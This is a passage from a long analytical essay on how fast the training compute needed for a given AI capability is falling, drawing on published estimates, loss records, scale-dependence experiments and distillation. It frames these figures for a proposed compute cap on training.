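Here k is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) while the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained in the same way. Ho and colleagues had enough data on three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would require e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute each year, so better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability about sixfold a year.

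The least certain part of the estimate is k. Estimating it from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute, so using them attributes more of the industry's improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, they found a ninefold fall, with a range of 3 to 40.

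They also tried fitting lines, which gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They put these results in an appendix because they thought them unreliable. Scher objects that the appendix uses more models than the main analysis, which relies entirely on twelve Llama models. This is a fair objection, but the extra data does not help much when the estimates still differ by a factor of 200.

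Ho and colleagues excluded models that they knew were distilled from others, so their estimate is closer than Scher's to the compute floor for models trained from scratch. The exclusion is imperfect because companies often do not disclose whether they trained on another model's outputs.

### Reasons to distrust the numbers

In February 2026 Anson Ho, lead author on both statistical papers, surveyed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter. Published estimates of how fast the pretraining compute needed for a given ability is falling ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

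Much of the uncertainty comes from missing data, because the leading companies seldom publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. The line method is especially sensitive to bad estimates because it keeps the model with the least compute at each level. If a model's compute is badly underestimated, the model will stay on the line and make it too steep. Scher found that a couple of wrong entries in Epoch AI's database had pushed an early version of the result to 200-fold.

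The researcher Parker Whitfill raised a different problem with Ho's 2024 model, which treated every laboratory as having equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the model attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods, and its estimate of how fast compute requirements are falling is too slow. If small laboratories make up for having fewer chips with better methods, the estimate is too fast. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and concedes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

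Developers also train their models for questions like those in well-known tests. A small recent model may therefore match a large old one on those tests and still be worse at most other things. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, because some of what models learn carries over to other tasks. The problem could matter more for dangerous capabilities. Developers work hard on coding, which is close to what a hacker needs, so the measured rates may apply fairly well to cyberattack. They have much less reason to optimise a model for the practical difficulties of making a pathogen.

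Most estimates of training compute leave out post-training. Scher believed that post-training added less than 10% for the great majority of models in the data, but named Grok 4 as an exception. As companies use more reinforcement learning, comparisons that count the ability it produces but omit the compute it uses will make the compute needed for a given ability appear to fall faster than it does. There is not enough public information to correct for this.

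| Estimate | Models or period covered | Yearly fall | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023, pretraining | 3× | 2× to 5× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 179 models up to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | The same | 9× | 3× to 40× | 13 months |
| Scher, median line | 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across lines | 10 months |
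| Scher, weighted mean | The same | 57× | The same | 7 months |
| Scher, forecast | The year from December 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× | 9 months |
| Anson Ho, best guess | All training, early 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | 12 months |

For finished models, a reasonable working figure is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. Ho's rough check, using the MMLU scores of gpt-oss-20b, GPT-3 and other GPT models, gives a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year. Ho also points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold rate implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between two models with broadly similar designs. Better data may explain part of that gain, and some methods reduce compute by more in larger training runs.

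### Magic's comparison with the open models

The estimates above compare models that differ in almost every way. The NanoGPT speedrun offers a more controlled comparison, since volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on the same chips. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. This took roughly two years, so training became about six times faster each year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. Some of the speedup comes from using the chips more efficiently, which doesn't reduce the number of FLOP needed.

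Magic found that many changes that help tiny models do nothing for large ones. It therefore tested every proposed change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute, and kept the change only if the trend suggested it would help in a large training run. By September 2026, Magic's methods were about 500 times more efficient than its late-2024 methods. Much of that gain was catching up, since the 2024 methods were several times less efficient than those DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

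To compare itself with other companies, Magic trained four models with about 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and measured how well each predicted text that it had kept out of their training data. It reported the loss in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into different tokens. Magic then drew a curve through its four results and found the compute at which the curve reached a rival's loss. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, had a loss of 0.202 on private code. Magic's curve reaches that loss at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, while DeepSeek used 9.67 × 10²⁴, 48 times as much.

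The code came from Magic's own repositories and from private ones it had bought from other startups, so the rival models are unlikely to have seen it. For test material from the internet, Magic removed overlapping documents from its own training data. It couldn't do this for its rivals, and any overlap in their training data would make Magic's advantage look smaller. Another company, Fireworks, checked the rivals' results using its own software.

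The curve is nearly flat in this region, so small errors in loss cause large errors in estimated compute. Judging by the results for V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash, a 1% error in a rival's loss would change the ratio by a factor of about 1.5. The ratio of 48 could then become 32 or 72, but the advantage would remain.

The choice of test matters more than this. The table shows how many times more compute each rival used than Magic would need to reach the same loss. Kimi K2 is from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Nemotron 3 Ultra is from Nvidia.

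| Text to predict | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Research papers, all fields | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Computer science papers | 120× | 108× | 69× |
| Engineering papers | 48× | 49× | 38× |
| Physics papers | 29× | 29× | 24× |
| Mathematics papers | 21× | 16× | 22× |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127× | 58× | 15× |

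The worked solutions are the least trustworthy of these tests. Magic had another model, Kimi K3, write them, so a model can do well partly by being familiar with how AI models write. Even without that test, Magic's advantage over V4 Pro is almost six times larger in computer science than in mathematics. Part of Magic's compute saving comes from choosing what its model should be good at. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, and it deliberately gave less attention to subjects such as sport, local news and facts about notable people.

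The ratios for Kimi K2 can be converted to rough yearly rates, because Moonshot released that model in July 2025, 14 months before Magic's announcement. On private code, a 31-fold fall in 14 months is about 19-fold a year, compared with 11-fold for mathematics papers and 55-fold for computer science papers. Each rate again rests on only two data points, and closed laboratories may have had equally efficient methods earlier. Still, the comparison uses base models and freshly collected text, so neither long reasoning nor practice on familiar exams can explain the falls. The old threefold estimate is therefore hard to maintain, at least for the fields that developers care about most.

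The saving looks smaller when the models have to solve problems. After a short run of reinforcement learning, Magic's 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP model scored far below V4 Pro on 400 competition math problems. The 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP model, after the same kind of run, solved 72%, against V4 Pro's 65%. Magic therefore matched V4 Pro on these problems with about a sixth of DeepSeek's pretraining compute. The real saving may be larger, because DeepSeek presumably did much more reinforcement learning, but nobody has demonstrated a 48-fold saving for a finished model.

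### OpenAI's loss record

Magic could not test the base models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because they are not public. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed how its own base models had improved, with figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of its code. Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

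METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, the curve would instead gradually flatten as compute grows.

OpenAI's figures can't be converted into a rate of algorithmic progress because they don't include training FLOP. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates.

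Even the total is uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the unavoidable minimum loss E for its code. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a third of the loss above E, as in the C4 fit. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, and the model that began to produce important mathematics had 0.76. That improvement corresponds to about 5 times as much effective compute if E is 0.3 for OpenAI's code, and about 40 times as much if E is 0.6.

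Some of the sudden change may be a measurement artefact. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024. The early slope would then be too shallow and the sevenfold ratio too high, although a change in 2024 can't explain a break in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

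A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used its unused capacity for a few larger runs in quick succession. The timing fits, because five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a very large run takes three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain but considers this the explanation that others must improve on.

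If work piled up for two years, the early slope understates how fast methods were improving and the later one overstates it. The figure fell from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, and that average fall of roughly 0.06 a year is probably a better guide to the long run than either slope. Pachocki's forecast also supports this. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. OpenAI would be unlikely to predict that if it thought the avalanche had already begun in February 2026.

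Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that methods are improving faster. METR studied the company's models with a capability index and found an acceleration that was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", according to a sentence quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). METR was not allowed to publish most of the data. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew the graph and found that it could be fitted quite well by one jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times steeper. dprkay thinks that progress at Anthropic was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast as before. If these estimates hold up, the acceleration is real but much less than sevenfold.

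OpenAI's loss also broke from its trend, while broader measures of ability did not. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation that METR published on 5 December. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss depends on predicting one token at a time, whereas a finished model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model could therefore improve much more at single predictions than at long chains of reasoning. METR reviewed the note proposing this explanation less thoroughly than its usual reports.

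### From lower loss to a dangerous ability

When a company reaches an old loss with less compute, it has lowered the from-scratch floor for predicting that kind of text. This is also some evidence about more useful abilities because, as Kaplan notes, developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a base model with a given loss can become a weak or a strong finished model, depending on what its developer does after pretraining. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same loss on private code (0.203 and 0.202), but V4 Pro solved 65% of Magic's competition problems and Nemotron solved 27%.

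OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material, which weakens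 the suspicion that OpenAI's record looks impressive only because newer models train on more code.

So estimates based on loss alone probably understate how fast the compute requirement is falling for finished models. A developer who reaches V4 Pro's loss in 2027 will also be able to apply a year of better post-training. However, Ivanov's models were all open-weight, and their developers may have learned from stronger closed models, which may account for part of the half that loss does not explain.

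Loss is also an average over a particular collection of text, and a dangerous ability may depend on a very small part of that text. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Conversely, a model might lower its average loss by getting better at predicting the routine parts of a program, without getting better at spotting the one line that an attacker could exploit.

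OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news, but this forecast rests on one company's experience with one sample of code. The fastest measured gains are in code and computer science, so they bear most directly on cyberattack and automated AI research. There is no comparable measurement for biological weapons, and a rate borrowed from another field could be far off, since Magic's results in computer science and mathematics differ sixfold.

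## Whether efficiency gains reach small training runs

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. If the savings come mostly in large runs, the compute needed at the frontier could fall tenfold a year while a group with a few rented chips hardly benefits. Experiments on small models suggest that their training efficiency has improved only about 1.6-fold a year. But those models were trained with around 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the cap that MIRI proposes, so regulators can be less confident that gains are also slow in runs just under the cap.

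### Shifting the curve or changing its slope

Suppose a new method triples efficiency at every scale. A run of 10¹⁸ FLOP then does as well as 3 × 10¹⁸ did before, and a run of 10²⁴ does as well as 3 × 10²⁴ did. On a graph of loss against compute, the whole curve shifts left. Researchers call this a scale-independent gain.

A scale-dependent gain changes the slope of the curve. Suppose the old method halves the loss above the unavoidable minimum E with every thousandfold increase in compute, the new method halves it with every hundredfold increase, and the two are equal at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The new method's advantage then grows with the size of the run:

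| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 0.1× (a loss) |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1× (none) |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10× |
| 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000× |

This invention doesn't help a developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and one limited to 10¹⁶ would do better with the old method. But an ability that used to need 10²⁷ FLOP now needs 10²⁴, and one that needed 10²¹ now needs 10²⁰. A scale-dependent gain therefore lowers the from-scratch floor most for the hardest abilities.

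### From LSTMs to transformers

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of threefold progress a year implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They started with a tiny modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. (The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind almost all current language models.) They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

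| Part of the model or its training | Older version | Newer version | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalisation, which keeps numbers in a workable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, the rule for updating parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.7× to 1.9× |
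| Schedule for the size of the updates | Several | Several | Under 1.05× |

The savings from separate changes overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues simultaneously reversed four of the changes made since 2017, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.43 times predicted by multiplying the separate estimates. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Studies that test inventions one at a time will therefore tend to overstate their combined gain.

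Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 11 million. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A transformer with the older parts improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one, so the gains from those smaller inventions don't seem to depend on scale.

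Extending the trend to the 2025 compute frontier, which they put at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, gives a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch to early transformers accounts for a factor of 846. Almost another factor of ten comes from training with more data and fewer parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla. Together, these two changes make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts as two tenfold gains.

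The share could be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues assumed, based on other studies, that mixture-of-experts designs reduce the compute needed by a constant factor of two. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a reduction of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and finds that the reduction grows with compute. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), suggests instead that adding experts mostly shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope.

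### How far the trend can be trusted

Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the comparison at 10²³ extends the LSTM's curve by about six orders of magnitude and the transformer's by about five. Between the two measurements, compute grew 30-fold and the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 to 26. If the advantage keeps growing at that rate, it reaches roughly 14,000 at 10²³ FLOP. A second measurement of 20 would give 3,300 instead, and one of 32 would give 42,000, so an error of about a quarter in one small experiment changes the estimate by a factor of three or four.

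Gundlach and colleagues have already changed one of the two measurements by about that much. The revised version of their paper raises the transformer's advantage at the smaller scale from 6.3-fold to 7.9-fold.

The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Turning off one setting, dropout, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might find settings that improve the LSTM's slope. However, they also cite an earlier study of speech models that found a steeper slope for transformers. It is fairly safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but any estimate of its size at 10²³ FLOP is close to a guess.

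If the general picture is right, much of the progress that statistical studies attribute to steady invention comes from the transformer, a 2017 idea whose advantage grows with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) explains that if everyone had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, the statistical method would still show efficiency rising every year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM would keep widening. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of modern models at the frontier grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

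Building a larger transformer does not lower the from-scratch floor, and a group that already uses transformers cannot gain from switching to them again. This weakens the case for projecting the old threefold rate forward. Scher's faster estimates are less affected because they cover 2023 to 2025, well after the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, so the gains they measure must have another source.

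### The case for better data

Data is the most popular candidate. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger dataset that included a lot of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge said he had no detailed evidence, but suggested gathering some by training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same compute.

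Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and switching recipes over the same period cut it 3.7-fold. Here too the gains overlapped. The measured improvement from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

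So at small scale, better data seems to matter more than better algorithms, at least on these tests. But the choice of tests matters a great deal. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests reward knowledge of ordinary English web text. A developer who wanted a model for chemistry or hacking would choose different data and might get a much larger or smaller saving.

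Unlike the transformer's advantage, gains from selecting data may shrink in larger runs. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training on only the best pages, but a large run would have to repeat those pages many times. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that in small runs it was best to keep only the top 3% of the web pages in one collection. For 10²³ FLOP, the predicted best share was 10% in that collection and 30% in another. Gains from new optimisers may also shrink with scale. Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best ones trained a model of 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but a model of 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast.

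Ho thinks that data and scale-dependence both played a large part, but isn't convinced that either explanation works quantitatively. Some of the studies that found very fast progress had tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs, one of the most powerful kinds of better data. But models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale-dependent gains can.

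### What small runs have gained

Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and its tuning, add up to less than a tenfold efficiency gain, or about 30% a year. Byrnes treats other kinds of progress separately because they don't compound in the same way. Engineers can reduce the time chips sit idle, for instance, but the gains end once idle time reaches zero. Methods for handling long documents are valuable but hard to express as a saving in compute, and reinforcement learning mostly adds new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for old ones.

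To check this account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better engineering 2.5 and better data 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP needed, and together they cut it 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that the account is consistent with the nanochat result.

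In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which the data and model size are fixed. Entrants saved time almost entirely by using fewer FLOP. The contest began in 2024, but Gundlach treats its gains as a stand-in for everything learned since GPT-2. Spread over 2019 to 2026, the gains come to 1.6-fold a year, compared with sixfold a year during the contest itself. The lower rate is right if entrants mostly applied ideas that others had already found, but too low if they mostly invented new ones.

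| Source | Scale and period | Includes better data? | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2012–2023 | No | 1.58× |
| Gundlach, speedrun | Model the size of the smallest GPT-2, 2019–2026 | No | 1.61× |
| Gundlach, speedrun plus data | The same | Yes | 2.2× |
| Patel and Han | Up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | Yes | 1.57× |
| Byrnes's split for nanochat | GPT-2's level of ability, 2019–2026 | Yes | 1.7× |

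Some of this agreement is luck. The 1.58 in the first row includes the switch to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, after the switch, the same experiments imply only a 2.85-fold gain, or 1.3-fold a year. Gundlach calls the match with the speedrun suspiciously close. The sources also disagree about data. Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain came from using data better, for example by not training on the same text many times, and that better-quality text contributed perhaps a two- to fourfold gain.

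Still, every estimate in the table is well below the tenfold gain a year that Ho suggests for training in general. At 1.6-fold a year, a tenfold fall in required compute takes about five years instead of one. Efficiency gains therefore appear to help developers limited to 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP less than they help large laboratories.

The legal thresholds are far above that level. A run of 10²³ FLOP, like the smaller of Magic's two largest runs, is a hundred thousand times bigger than the runs Gundlach and colleagues interpolate to, and the transformer's advantage is already very large at that size. A regulator would need to know how much less a run of 10²⁴ FLOP gains from a new method than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP does, but none of the experiments above measured this.

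### Can researchers find the improvements with little compute?

The floor will fall more slowly if researchers need huge runs to discover better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used for their published experiments. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Capping the total compute for experiments at the amount used to train GPT-2 (about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's database) would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips.

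In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson reached a gloomier conclusion for researchers without much compute. Josephson argues that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The argument draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which Josephson co-wrote with Sanderson, Foley and colleagues. From published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7-fold each for rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, which they class as compute-independent.

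They also tested some of the methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two supposedly compute-dependent methods, both meant to make the model's comparison of tokens cheaper, did harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger:

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
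| Three compute-independent methods together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

These results support the theory only weakly. Neither compute-dependent method produced a gain at either size, and the gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size.

Barnett and Josephson can both be right because they weight innovations differently. Barnett counts them all equally, so a trick that saves 5% counts as much as the transformer. Josephson weights them by how much compute they save, so a few large advances dominate. Barnett also counts only the experiments that introduced an idea. The published papers omit the failed attempts and often the later runs that showed an idea still worked at scale.

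The transformer fits both accounts. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single A100 running at top speed could do in a day and a half. Sanderson and colleagues base their 20-fold figure on one of those runs, which used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. So the invention whose value grew most with scale took little compute to find and already looked impressive in a small test. Sanderson and colleagues say that their label describes where a method yields gains, and that researchers may first discover it in smaller experiments. Josephson's claim about development goes further than theirs.

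The Chinchilla correction is a better example for Josephson's argument. The old and new ways of dividing compute between data and parameters perform about equally well at around 10²⁰ FLOP, so a researcher working at that scale would have had little evidence of the mistake. Finding it required training many fairly large models. Similar improvements may exist at scales that nobody has reached, and some of them may make small models worse.

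Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, objected to Josephson that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that their "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can afford. Barnett's data support this. Excluding cases where it was negligible, the compute behind new innovations grew 2.5-fold a year, and the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 if the trend continues. However, these figures reflect how much compute well-funded researchers choose to use, and Barnett expects that they would use less if they had to.

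Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that a hard cap on training would hold up better than MIRI fears, because past progress would have been much slower without growing compute, and that there is therefore less need to ban algorithmic research. The comparison behind this argument holds compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the total gain is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. But MIRI's draft would allow monitored runs a million times larger. It would also let anyone run experiments of up to 10²² FLOP each without monitoring, and about half of Barnett's innovations took less than a fifth of that in total. A cap at that level would do little to stop people from finding better methods, so stopping them would still depend mostly on the draft's restrictions on research.

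## Distillation and small models that match large ones

Better algorithms and data lower the compute needed to reach a given capability from scratch, while distillation lowers it for developers who can learn from an existing model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". This is probably one reason why models that fit on a single graphics card matched a mid-range setting of OpenAI's GPT-5 about eight months after its release. But someone has to train the teacher first, and experiments suggest that training a teacher only to distil it takes more compute than training the small model directly.

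### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies one right answer at each position. If it reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model's loss on the last word depends only on the probability it gave to "Canberra". Given the same text, a teacher model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney, 2% to Melbourne and 1% to Perth. In distillation, the student model is trained to match all of these probabilities.

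Both models read the same text, and each computes a raw score z for every possible next token. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = e^(z/τ) / Σ e^(z/τ)

The sum runs over all the tokens. The temperature τ controls how evenly the probability is spread. At τ = 1 the teacher's probabilities are the ones above. At τ = 2 they become 65%, 18%, 10% and 7%, which makes the differences between the wrong answers easier to learn from. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss at each position is

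−τ² Σ p ln q

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training reduces it by changing only the student's parameters. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) explains that the factor τ² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which shrinks the corrections to the student to about 1/τ² of their size. The paper also recommends adding a little of the ordinary loss, since a small student can't match its teacher exactly and does better if it errs towards the right answer.

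The probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers are also informative. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that if an image-recognition teacher rates several labels as likely, the picture probably lies near the boundary between them, which a single correct label would not show. In the Australian example, a student learning from raw text would need to see the same context about 650 times to estimate Sydney's 7% probability to within a percentage point, while a student learning from the teacher gets its estimate the first time.

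The real saving is far less than 650-fold, because a student also learns from similar contexts and the teacher's estimates contain errors. Researchers do not agree on why distillation works. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations, including the information in the wrong answers and less noise in learning.

### Learning from text the teacher wrote

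To train a student to match the teacher's probabilities, a follower needs the teacher's raw scores, which companies with closed models seldom give out in full. The follower can still have the teacher write text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and train the student on it in the ordinary way. Each token is then a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student learns less from it than from the full set. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained only on the teacher's most likely token became overconfident, while students trained on the full probabilities did not.

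This text is valuable because a reasoning model writes out the steps for solving a hard problem, where a web page may give the answer in one line. The model will do this for whichever problems the follower chooses.

A student model that has seen only the teacher's solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. "On-policy" distillation addresses this by having the student write the solution and the teacher give its probabilities for each token. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes one such experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and the trend suggested that 70% would take about two million prompts. On-policy distillation then brought it to 70% in about 150 training steps, using between a ninth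 and a thirtieth of the compute. The same source cites Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 GPU hours for reinforcement learning.

Running for 1,800 hours at an A100's top speed takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and on chips three times as fast it would be 6 × 10²¹. Both figures are below the 10²² FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use without monitoring. Neither includes the student's pretraining or any compute used for the teacher.

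### From DistilBERT to DeepSeek's students

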